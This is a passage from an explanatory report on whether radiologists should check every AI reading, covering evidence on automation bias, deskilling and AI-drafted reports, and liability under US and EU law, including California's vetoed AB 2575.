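The pairs overruled the AI on 93 women with cancer whom it had correctly recalled. Radiologists had originally found 13 of these cancers at screening, 28 had appeared before the next screening, and 52 had been found at that next screening. The other 80 women might have been diagnosed earlier if the pairs had followed the AI.

But many of these decisions were reasonable given what the pairs could see. The researchers knew the exact site of the cancer in 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of those 84 the AI had marked the wrong place. A reader who examined the marked area and found nothing had good reason to dismiss the alarm. In 24 women, the AI had marked the cancer and nothing else.

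The pairs' review also raised specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%, which spared about 3,900 healthy women a recall. Final sensitivity was slightly higher with AI as the second reader (49.2%) than with two human readers (48.0%). Both figures are low because they include cancers that appeared up to 39 months later. Removing the human review would have kept more of the early diagnoses, but it would also have led to thousands of unnecessary tests.

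### What happens in a working hospital?

Most of these experiments showed readers more disease and more AI errors than they would see at work. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) instead followed 389 radiologists in an American hospital system as they read 117,063 CT scans for suspected blood clots in the lung. The radiologists agreed with the AI on 84% of the scans it flagged and 97% of those it passed as clear.

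We can learn little from the 97% figure about how many errors the radiologists caught. Most scans the software marks as negative will have no clot, so a radiologist who agreed with every negative result would nearly always be right. The 3% on which they disagreed could include almost all of the clots the software missed, or very few.

Radiologists also rejected fewer of the AI's alerts over time, from 30% in the first year to 12% in the second, after which the rate levelled off. They may have learned that the alerts were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them so carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell which, because agreement rates don't show who was right. Patients' death rates stayed roughly the same after the hospitals introduced the software, which is somewhat reassuring, but many things besides the reading of a scan affect whether a patient survives.

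The averages hide large differences between individuals. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's alerts and others accepted nearly all of them, with no clear relationship to experience. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), which covered 140 radiologists and 15 chest X-ray tasks, also found that years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI did not reliably predict whether a radiologist benefited from AI assistance.

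This result is compatible with the finding that experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better, because Yu and colleagues measured the overall effect of AI help, including cases in which the AI was right and an experienced reader had less to gain. But it does mean that requiring a senior checker by law would not guarantee a good one.

### Are a person and AI together better than AI alone?

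Most trials of medical AI compare doctors who use it with doctors who don't. In MASAI, for example, radiologists with AI support found more cancers than radiologists without it. Such a trial can show whether a hospital should give its radiologists AI. Evaluating a human-in-the-loop rule requires knowing whether adding a radiologist improves on the AI's results, but far fewer studies include the AI working alone.

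Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed more than 100 experiments from many fields, comparing each combination of a person and AI with whichever did better alone. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combining them improved results where people outperformed the AI, but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone.

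Two years later, a larger analysis of 420 papers on generative AI, the type that produces text or images, had a similar result (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons because most experiments didn't test the AI alone.

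In a randomised study that Sánchez describes, 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The investigators suggested that doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression, but they did not test this.

These averages should not decide a rule about radiology. They mix very different tasks. The 2026 analysis also left out simple predictive models and relied on AI agents to find the papers and extract the data, with only small checks by its authors. The averages still undermine the assumption that a human check can only add safety. The check is most likely to do harm where the software is already better than the person checking it, as the formula also implies.

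### Why do checkers miss errors?

People who see an answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it, which is called anchoring. In one experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from AI or from a human expert. In the French mammogram experiment, however, radiologists were about twice as likely to correct a wrong reading by the AI as an equally wrong reading by a colleague. Their corrections of the AI mostly removed false alarms. Sossavi and colleagues also describe 13 cancers that the AI marked correctly but the checkers dismissed, so greater suspicion of the AI may have led them to miss some cancers.

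An AI result can also change a doctor's confidence without changing what she sees. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents were asked why they had revised their assessments after seeing the AI's. When they changed the category, they sometimes said the AI had drawn attention to something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment.

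In PRAIM, there was one cancer per 5,800 examinations that the AI labelled normal, and each reading took 39 seconds. At those rates, a radiologist who read only such examinations would work for about 63 hours between one cancer and the next. It is hard to search every image carefully when cancers are that rare. Experiments with many AI errors can't reproduce this, so they may overstate how alert a checker stays in routine work, even if they exaggerate the problem of missed errors in other ways.

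People doing a narrow task can also miss things that are plainly visible. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83% of the radiologists did not notice it. The article suggests that AI could help by highlighting every abnormality. But a radiologist asked to confirm or reject the software's marks may search less carefully in the rest of the scan, where any abnormalities the software missed would be.

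**Time pressure.** *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites evidence that automation bias increases as output becomes harder to verify. The French experiment fits this pattern. Checkers removed 63% of the AI's false marks on coarse calcium deposits, which are usually easy to recognise as harmless, but only 21% of those on benign masses. A doubtful mass takes longer to assess, so a radiologist with a long queue has a reason to accept the software's answer. Sánchez notes that vigilance also declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads. If a hospital buys software to save reading time and then requires a full check of every result, it will either save less time or get less thorough checks.

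If an AI tool gives only a score, the radiologist has to check the whole image to verify it. Some products therefore add a heat map showing which area influenced the result, but the map can be wrong too. In a randomised study cited by *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, systematically biased AI predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 to 11.3 percentage points, and explanations did not prevent this. But the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI that explained its answers. The studies that provided explanations may have differed in other ways. Explanations could also help on average while making the occasional wrong answer more convincing.

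**People who have dismissed many false alarms may dismiss a correct one for the same reason.** In the NHS study, readers wrongly overruled the AI in 93 cases. They were dissatisfied with its assessment in 87% of those cases, compared with 48% of all the AI cases they reviewed. Earlier mammograms also influenced many of the wrong decisions. A mark that has looked the same for three years is usually harmless, but some slow-growing cancers change very little in that time.

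### What if the AI has drafted the report?

A drafted report is harder to check than a mark on an image. A radiologist can look for a nodule that the draft describes and delete the sentence if the nodule isn't there, but if the draft leaves out a nodule, she has to find it with no clue in the text about where to look.

The best evidence from live care is favourable, but it doesn't show how many of the AI's errors radiologists caught. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) studied 11,980 X-ray readings in which radiologists worked with an AI draft. Documentation was 15.5% more efficient, and other radiologists' ratings of the reports showed no change in clinical accuracy or text quality. Accuracy could have stayed the same because the radiologists corrected nearly all of the drafts' errors, or because they let some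 through but the drafts reminded them of findings they would have forgotten.

AI drafts may help less experienced doctors more. In the prospective study *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists who edited AI drafts wrote better reports than those who wrote from scratch, with average quality scores of 4.36 and 4.12. A senior radiologist then reviewed and finalised every report, so the result supports using AI drafts when two people check each one, which many departments could not afford.

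A doctor who signed current AI drafts of chest X-ray reports unchanged would pass on many omissions. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, describes a large study in which readers rated reports by AI and by radiologists. A finding was judged missing in 18.5% of ratings for AI reports and 17.8% for radiologists' reports. The readers accepted 70.5% of the AI reports and 73.3% of the radiologists' reports, so the AI was almost as good as the radiologists on these measures.

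Checkers also disagree about what needs correcting. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists reviewed AI-written reports and proposed 369 corrections. Only 74 (20%) came from more than one radiologist. For reports written by people, the share was 15%. Some corrections were clinically insignificant, so the radiologists did not necessarily miss hundreds of serious errors. But most rules require only one signature, and a report that one radiologist has approved may still contain statements that another would change.

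People who know that AI makes mistakes may still fail to catch them. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases with suggestions from a language model. Half of the doctors received suggestions with serious errors in three of the cases, and these doctors reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm even though it didn't prevent it.

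### Does relying on AI erode the skill needed to check it?

Even a good checker may get worse after years of using AI, because people can lose a skill when they rely on a tool for it. This loss is called *deskilling*. In the formula above, deskilling would lower the share of AI misses that a radiologist catches, and a hospital might not notice because results with AI would still look good.

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced such a system. They measured how often, in examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a benign growth that can turn into cancer. According to Sánchez, the rate was 28.4% in the three months before the system arrived and 22.4% in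 the three months after, a relative fall of about a fifth.

The study did not randomise doctors or patients, so deskilling is only one possible explanation. The patients examined without AI in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, for instance if doctors tended to use AI for the patients they were most worried about. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the differences they had recorded, but they could not adjust for those they hadn't recorded. With only three months of follow-up, the study also can't show whether the decline lasts.

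A Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. The table shows how often they found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
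|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly better or worse after using AI than before, once the results were adjusted for differences between patients. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they did the unassisted examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The effect might therefore last only while doctors are used to having help.

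The Norwegian result is too imprecise to rule out deskilling. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. Larger polyps are also easier to see than small adenomas, so the trial could have missed a decline in doctors' ability to find the small ones.

The Polish situation is closer to that of radiologists who must check every AI result, because these radiologists would keep using AI every day. But neither study involved reading scans. Unlike a colonoscopist, who has to notice growths in a moving picture while steering the camera, a radiologist can go back to a still image.

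**Trainees** face a different risk, that of never acquiring the skill. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI, but the trial showed no lasting improvement after they stopped using it. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase, so the trial could have missed a modest gain or loss. All seven had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so they were not complete beginners.

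*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* explains how the same thing might happen with scans. If software moves a scan with a brain bleed to the top of the queue and marks the bleed, the trainee sees the answer before she has looked for it herself, so she gets less practice at searching. Before-and-after studies like the Polish one can't measure this loss in people who have trained with AI from the start, because those trainees have no earlier unaided results for comparison.

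## Who answers when an AI-assisted reading is wrong?

In the United States, a patient whose cancer was missed will usually sue the radiologist who signed the report, and often the hospital too, even if software contributed to the mistake. In the EU, a new law makes it easier to claim against the software's manufacturer. If no doctor read the scan, the patient can claim only against the hospital and the manufacturer.

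Suppose the first section's patient, who has a persistent cough, gets a chest X-ray that shows a small tumour, but the X-ray is reported as normal. Ten months later, another doctor finds the cancer, which has spread. Whom the patient can sue and what she must prove depend on why the report was wrong.

### What must she prove against the radiologist or the hospital?

An American patient who sues a doctor for malpractice must prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her harm. The duty is rarely in dispute. To decide whether there was a breach, a court compares the doctor's conduct with the *standard of care*, meaning what a reasonably competent radiologist would have done in the same circumstances. A missed tumour doesn't prove a breach, because competent radiologists miss some tumours. Each side usually calls other radiologists as expert witnesses,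 who, unlike the defendant at the time, know that there was a tumour to find.

Causation can be harder to prove. Suppose a prompt diagnosis would have given the patient a 70% chance of survival and the delay cut it to 40%. If she dies, her family can argue that she would probably have lived. If the delay instead cut her chance from 40% to 20%, she would probably have died anyway, and under the traditional rule the family recovers nothing. Many states now allow some compensation for the lost chance itself.

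A hospital is generally liable for the negligence of its employees. Many American radiologists work for separate practices, so a patient suing the hospital may have to show that it presented the radiologist as its own. The hospital can also be negligent itself, for example if it never tested the software on its own equipment or gave radiologists too little time to read scans.

In the EU, each member state has its own malpractice law, which generally requires proof of fault. In Germany, for example, if a doctor made a gross error, the court presumes that it caused the harm unless the doctor proves otherwise. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025. As Micallef Grimaud (2026) explains in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, national law therefore still largely governs these claims, apart from product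 liability.

### When can she claim against the manufacturer?

American product liability is mostly state law. The patient would typically argue that the software had a defective design or that the manufacturer failed to warn of its weaknesses. Some courts have doubted whether software counts as a product. The manufacturer can also argue that it only had to warn the doctor, whom the law treats as a "learned intermediary" between manufacturer and patient. In 2008 the Supreme Court barred most state-law claims over devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review. Most radiology AI reached the market through a less strict review, so its makers generally don't have that protection.

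Christoph Wald of the American College of Radiology says that in the United States the radiologist is liable, rather than the AI company, because a licensed physician must approve the AI's findings, according to Medical Brief's *AI changing radiology, but not replacing human input* (2025). He may be right about who ends up paying, but a doctor's approval doesn't automatically defeat a product liability claim against the company, and a court can hold both liable.

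EU law will soon favour the patient more clearly. The Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) expressly treats software as a product. The patient must prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed her, but not that anyone was careless.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the instructions, the reasonably foreseeable uses and, for a product meant to prevent harm, any failure to prevent it. Even so, one missed tumour may not be enough to show that the software is defective. If the manufacturer states that its software misses one tumour in ten, a court might decide that nobody was entitled to expect better. The patient would have a stronger case if the software missed one in three on images from older X-ray machines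 and the instructions didn't mention it.

She is unlikely to have those figures. If her claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results for small tumours. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses, or if the software breached a mandatory safety requirement designed to prevent the kind of harm she suffered. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, she may only need to show that one is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

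Article 13 matters most for human review. It prevents a manufacturer from reducing what it owes the patient because a radiologist also missed the tumour, though the manufacturer may try to recover a share from the hospital afterwards under national law. The manufacturer also can't use a contract with the hospital to limit the patient's claim.

The manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available. But arguing that the defect arose after the sale is no defence if the cause was one of the manufacturer's own updates or its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

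### When do the new EU rules take effect?

The directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. In May, the EU corrected this date from 9 December. Software that a hospital already uses stays under the 1985 rules, so both regimes will apply for some time, as Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) points out. A major update can bring old software under the new rules because, under the directive's preamble, a substantially modified product counts as newly marketed.

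Member states must also write the directive into national law. Less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no publicly known progress. Germany, one of the twelve, published its law on 27 October. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) says German courts will be able to order disclosure from third parties too, including suppliers and market surveillance authorities. On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had still not published a draft. Patients generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so those in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on older law at first.

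The UK has not followed yet. Its Law Commission proposed on 8 October 2026 that software and AI should count as products, and expects to publish its final report in late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

### One missed cancer, four ways

| What happened | Strongest claim in the US | Strongest claim in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| AI flagged the tumour and the radiologist dismissed it | Malpractice | Malpractice under national law |
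| AI missed it and the radiologist agreed | Malpractice, if a competent reader would have seen it | Malpractice on the same condition, or a product claim |
| The radiologist signed without looking | Malpractice, and perhaps negligence by the hospital | The same, under national law |
| No radiologist was involved | Negligence by the hospital, or a product claim | A product claim, or negligence by the hospital |

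If the AI flagged the tumour and the radiologist dismissed the alert, the patient's lawyer can show the court the mark on the X-ray as evidence that the tumour was visible. The radiologist can reply that most alerts are false. In the first section's example, 99 of 104 flagged patients had no cancer, and a radiologist who never dismissed an alert would do little to help those patients. The court has to decide whether a competent radiologist could have dismissed this alert. In both the US and the EU, a claim against the manufacturer would be weak, because the software flagged the tumour.

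If the AI also missed the tumour, the radiologist may cite its negative result as evidence that the tumour was hard to see, though software sometimes misses tumours that are obvious to people. If expert witnesses persuade the court that a competent reader would have seen the tumour, the radiologist is liable whatever the AI concluded. If it was too subtle for a competent reader to see, the malpractice claim fails and the patient must turn to the manufacturer. The patient would then have to show that the software was defective and that sound software would have led to an earlier diagnosis. The EU's disclosure rules and presumptions would help with both. The patient may still get nothing if the radiologist read competently and the software was as accurate as anyone was entitled to expect.

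A radiologist who signs without opening the image has clearly breached the standard of care, and the viewing software's log may prove it. The patient must still show that a proper reading would have found the tumour, unless a rule like Germany's reverses the burden of proof. If a careful radiologist would have missed it too, the failure to look did not legally cause her harm. The hospital may be directly liable if it set an unmanageable workload or designed a release screen that hid the images. If the software was also defective, the patient could claim against its maker. The maker might object that it had instructed radiologists to read every X-ray, but an EU court would also consider whether signing without looking was a reasonably foreseeable use.

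If no radiologist was involved, the patient can't claim that one misread her X-ray, as she would in an ordinary malpractice case. She could claim that the hospital was negligent in letting software report it, for instance because the software was meant only for people without symptoms. In the US, breaking a licensing law might support that claim. Otherwise she needs a product liability claim, which again depends on the accuracy she was entitled to expect. She could argue that software that replaces a radiologist should miss no more than a radiologist would, but courts have yet to settle this. Under EU law, a hospital that substantially modified the software, say by raising the score at which it flags an X-ray, might count as the manufacturer.

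### What do jurors make of a radiologist who disagreed with AI?

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI changes how the public judges a radiologist who missed something. Participants acted as jurors in a case about a brain bleed or one about a missed cancer. There were 652 people in one group and 682 in the other, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

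Each participant read one of five versions. The control version did not mention AI. In the other four, the AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and jurors either learned its error rate or did not. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed:

| What jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
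|---|---:|
| No AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist missed the bleed in every version of the case. The share of jurors who sided against her was almost 20 percentage points higher when the AI had found the bleed than when there was no AI, and about six points lower when the AI had missed it too. The six-point difference could be chance, with roughly 130 jurors per version. Learning the AI's error rate made jurors more lenient, and AuntMinnie reports that this was true even when the AI had found the bleed.

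Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic that gets everything right. Jurors may also have had a sensible reason for their verdict, since an alert is some evidence that the bleed was visible. That evidence is weaker the more often the AI's alerts are false, so the error rate should matter in court.

In a follow-up experiment, 282 people acting as jurors read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with stroke symptoms. The AI correctly flagged a brain bleed on the CT scan, but the radiologist found none, and the patient received a drug that makes bleeding worse. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes two versions of the case. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, she read it both before and after seeing the result. According to Penn State, nearly 75% of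 jurors thought she had failed in her duty of care when she read the scan once, compared with 53% when she read it twice. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading twice would take longer but reduce liability.

The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions, so the second reading protected her but did not help the patient. Reading first without AI might still help real patients by reducing anchoring.

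These experiments can't show how often patients would win in court. The jurors read short summaries, whereas a real jury hears opposing experts and deliberates. Most malpractice claims also end before a jury decides them. But lawyers settle cases with likely verdicts in mind, so jurors' attitudes can affect settlements too.

### Does liability encourage radiologists to follow the AI?

Liability gives radiologists a strong reason to act on alerts. A radiologist who dismisses a correct alert leaves a record that a lawyer can show to a jury. If she sends a healthy patient for a CT scan, the patient suffers some worry and receives a small dose of radiation but is unlikely to sue. The radiologist's safest course legally is to recall every patient the software flags, although most of them have no cancer. That would remove much of the benefit of human review, which spared thousands of healthy women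 a recall in the NHS study.

Radiologists have less incentive to follow a negative result. If the software finds nothing but the radiologist sees a suspicious shadow, reporting it carries little legal risk for her. But she may not look hard enough to see it. A court may find that missing a subtle tumour was understandable, and the software's negative result may make the miss seem more so.

Other experiments suggest that following AI is not always the safer legal choice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a drug dose. Accepting advice to give standard care reduced the doctor's perceived liability, but rejecting advice to give unusual care gave no similar protection. Participants cared about ordinary medical practice as well as the AI's advice,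 and it isn't yet clear what ordinary practice is for a radiologist who disagrees with an alert.

### Can an error be nobody's fault?

A court can order a manufacturer to pay without deciding that anyone deserves blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody deserves blame for what a learning machine does. We normally hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they could know and control how it would behave. A learning machine's behaviour comes from its data and experience rather than a programmer's rules, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict it. If it causes harm, no person meets the usual conditions for responsibility, and the machine can't be responsible either. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas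 of responsibility can't close.

In radiology the gap is probably smaller than he feared. The manufacturer can measure how many tumours its software misses, even though nobody can predict which patients' tumours those will be, and the hospital can decide whether that is acceptable. Both can be responsible for that choice. Most radiology software also stays the same between updates, so its makers can test the version that hospitals will use. The gap remains for errors that reasonable testing would not have revealed.

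The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish raised almost the opposite concern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the person nearest to an automated system can protect the system and its makers by absorbing the blame for its failure, even if that person had little control over it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in those conditions.

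A radiologist could be in the same position if her hospital bought the software, set her quota and left her a few seconds for each X-ray. She would be sued because she signed the reading, while the people who designed that arrangement might never have to defend it. The comparison is much weaker if she had enough time, saw the AI's mark and dismissed it after a glance. She had real control over the result, and blaming her doesn't shield anyone else.

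In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which is mainly about weapons and self-driving cars, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for the kind of control that would justify holding someone responsible. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts of the situation. The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to recognise that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

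Software that reports normal X-rays on its own could meet both conditions. It might track the hospital's reasons if it sent doubtful images to a radiologist and if the hospital could lower the threshold when it wanted to miss fewer cancers. It might meet the tracing condition if a clinical lead knew its error rates and accepted responsibility for using it. But a consultant who signs and releases forty reports without reading them gives the hospital very little control. The theory doesn't specify how much the responsible person has to understand, so a hospital could too easily claim to meet the conditions.

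### What does a signature secure if the signer could not have known better?

Suppose a radiologist looked carefully at a scan and signed the report, but missed a tumour so faint that no competent radiologist would have seen it, and the software gave no warning. Her signature identifies her as the responsible clinician, but it is hard to see what she did wrong. Punishing her wouldn't make the next radiologist more careful, because more care wouldn't have helped. The patient's malpractice claim would also fail because the radiologist didn't breach her duty of care, so her signature wouldn't secure compensation either.

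Those who defend sign-off can reply that accountability involves more than blame. The patient may want to know what happened, and a named radiologist can go through the X-ray with her, explain why the tumour was hard to see and correct the record. The radiologist can also report the error to the hospital so that it checks other patients' images. A licensing board can question the radiologist under rules that don't apply to a software company. A company's complaints department is a poor substitute for this kind of accountability, which may matter to many patients as much as money.

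This is a good argument for having a named professional, but it doesn't show that she must have read the X-ray beforehand. A clinical lead who supervised autonomous software could meet the patient, review the image and explain why the hospital had trusted the software. The radiologist's one advantage is that she can describe what she saw and thought when she read the image. If she signed without looking, she can't do this, and she may also know less than the clinical lead about why the software failed.

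The radiologist can explain the software's part in the error only if she has information such as its score for this X-ray and its record on similar tumours. Without that information, she can answer few of the patient's questions about the software.

### Should the developer be liable when AI acts alone?

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of doctors in the United States, holds in its 2019 policy on AI that developers of autonomous systems for screening, diagnosis or treatment are best placed to manage liability for system failures and misdiagnoses. It says developers must accept that liability, carry suitable insurance and reflect the liability in their contracts with users. If a requirement to use an AI system prevents doctors from reducing the risk, the AMA assigns all applicable liability to whoever issued the requirement. It has also campaigned to limit doctors'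 liability for using AI.

A doctors' association has an obvious interest in this position, but there are good reasons for it. The developer chooses the training data, knows most about the software's weaknesses and can fix them for every hospital at once. It can also spread the cost of compensation across its customers. At least one company, the maker of the eye-disease test IDx-DR, carries malpractice insurance and takes responsibility for the test's diagnostic errors when clinics use it as intended.

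However, the developer can't control whether a clinic takes poor photographs or uses IDx-DR on patients with symptoms, for whom it isn't intended. If the developer had to pay for those errors too, the clinic would have less reason to prevent them. It would be fairer for the developer to answer for errors within the intended use and the clinic for errors outside it. A small developer might also go bankrupt after one faulty update, so patients would need the insurance the AMA recommends.

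This approach works less well when a radiologist reviews each case, because she and the software both influence the result. Fergus Gleeson, a radiologist in Oxford, told a European congress in March 2026 that doctors who act on an algorithm, not the company, will be responsible if something goes wrong (AuntMinnieEurope, *Does AI toll the beginning of the end for chest x-ray reporting?*, 2026). He compared suing the company to suing a social media platform over its users' posts. But under the EU's new directive, a manufacturer whose defective software contributed to the harm remains liable to the patient even if a doctor was also at fault.

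### California's AB 2575 and the doctor who fails to override

California considered a narrower rule of this kind in Assembly Bill 2575. If software misses a patient's tumour and the radiologist accepts its result, the manufacturer might argue that her failure to override the software was a *superseding cause*, a later event that breaks the legal link between the software's error and the harm. According to the California Legislature's *Bill Text*, the bill would have barred this defence for anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the system, so it would have applied to hospitals as well as manufacturers. California law already prevents defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

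The bill's effect might have been modest. Under ordinary tort law, another person's foreseeable negligence rarely breaks the causal link between a manufacturer's fault and a patient's injury, and a manufacturer can easily foresee that radiologists will miss some of its software's errors. The patient would also still have had to prove her case against the manufacturer. But she would not have had to argue in court about whether the radiologist's negligence broke the link, because the bill would have settled that in advance.

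AB 2575 would also have barred employers from retaliating against clinicians for following or overriding an AI system while exercising professional judgment, and would have let clinicians complain to the state's labor commissioner, according to Holland & Knight. This could have reduced the pressure from employers to defer to AI, but not the pressure from juries.

National Nurses United (2026), whose California affiliate co-sponsored the bill, argued that it would stop companies from making health workers scapegoats. The California Hospital Association, in a letter with groups representing doctors and insurers, objected that the bill would let workers override AI without review or supervision, which could harm patients. David Simon, the association's spokesman, told Capitol Weekly that a clinician whose override harmed a patient would be "insulated from remedial actions". The bill's author,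 Assemblymember Liz Ortega, replied that clinicians would still have to meet the standard of care. The two sides were partly discussing different things, because a bill can leave a patient's malpractice claim intact and still make it harder for an employer to discipline the clinician.

Governor Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September 2026, the day he signed AB 1979, which protects clinicians' independent judgment. He objected that the labor commissioner lacked the expertise to decide questions about clinical standards, and according to Holland & Knight, he also considered the bill's test for retaliation impractical. He did not discuss the superseding-cause provision in his veto message, according to the physician Azra Bihorac in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). The veto doesn't show, then, that he opposed that provision. For now, a manufacturer or hospital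 in California can still argue that the radiologist should have caught the software's mistake and that her failure ends its liability.

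## Who wants a radiologist kept on every report, who does not, and why?

The main American radiologists' organisation wants a physician to review AI results before they affect a patient's care. Some hospital executives want software to read scans first and radiologists to see only what it flags. At least one prominent chest radiologist thinks many X-rays don't need a radiologist. The two sides partly agree, because some defenders of human reading accept autonomous AI for limited tasks, such as recognising normal chest X-rays.

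### What the professional bodies ask for

Howard Fleishon, chair of the American College of Radiology (ACR), and Bruce Haffty, chair of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), wrote to the FDA after its February 2020 workshop on AI in radiology. They asked the agency not to create a route to approval for autonomous AI yet, including software that only identifies normal examinations. Ridley reports in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* that they argued scanners and imaging methods vary so much that software might fail when moved to a new hospital, and that nobody had a clear way to ensure it stayed accurate. They also wanted assurance that software could use context and notice secondary findings as a physician does. They thought this level of safety was "a long way off".

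Some of the letter's points have since been addressed. Trials have tested AI on hundreds of thousands of mammograms, and Vara now monitors its software at each screening site. The point about secondary findings still stands, because the trials counted only breast cancers.

In January 2024 both organisations joined the European Society of Radiology and the Canadian and Australasian colleges in a statement on the practical and ethical problems of AI, which AuntMinnieEurope's *Global societies issue statement on use of radiology AI* summarises. The statement also suggests ways to judge whether a tool is suitable for autonomous use. The five societies therefore accepted that a product might qualify for autonomous use, a softer position than in the 2020 letter.

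The ACR's *Model Legislative Language* (2024), a working draft for lawmakers, is stricter. It would require a licensed physician to check and validate all relevant AI output before anyone made a decision about the patient's care. The physician would have to be qualified to interpret the images without the software and free to overrule it. Hospitals would have to record, at a minimum, how often physicians overruled it.

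This is a demanding human-in-the-loop requirement. It would exclude the specially trained radiographers who report many X-rays in the NHS, because they are not physicians. The ACR also drafted a version covering all medical AI, which likewise requires that the user be able to do the task unaided. That version seems to rule out IDx-DR in general practice, since few general practitioners can grade retinal photographs themselves.

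ACR (2025) made a further argument for human reading in comments to the FDA, describing radiologists' final reports as the main standard against which hospitals should measure AI. A hospital can check whether its software has started to miss blood clots by comparing the software's results with what radiologists reported. If nobody reads the scans that the software passes as normal, the hospital cannot make that comparison for those scans.

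This is a good reason for radiologists to read some of those scans, but a random sample could be enough. A radiologist's report is also a weaker standard if the radiologist saw the AI's answer first. The ACR acknowledged in the same comments that fatigue and automation bias affect how often radiologists agree with AI. It added that a radiologist can't easily verify some of AI's measurements and risk scores. Yet its model bill would require a physician to validate them.

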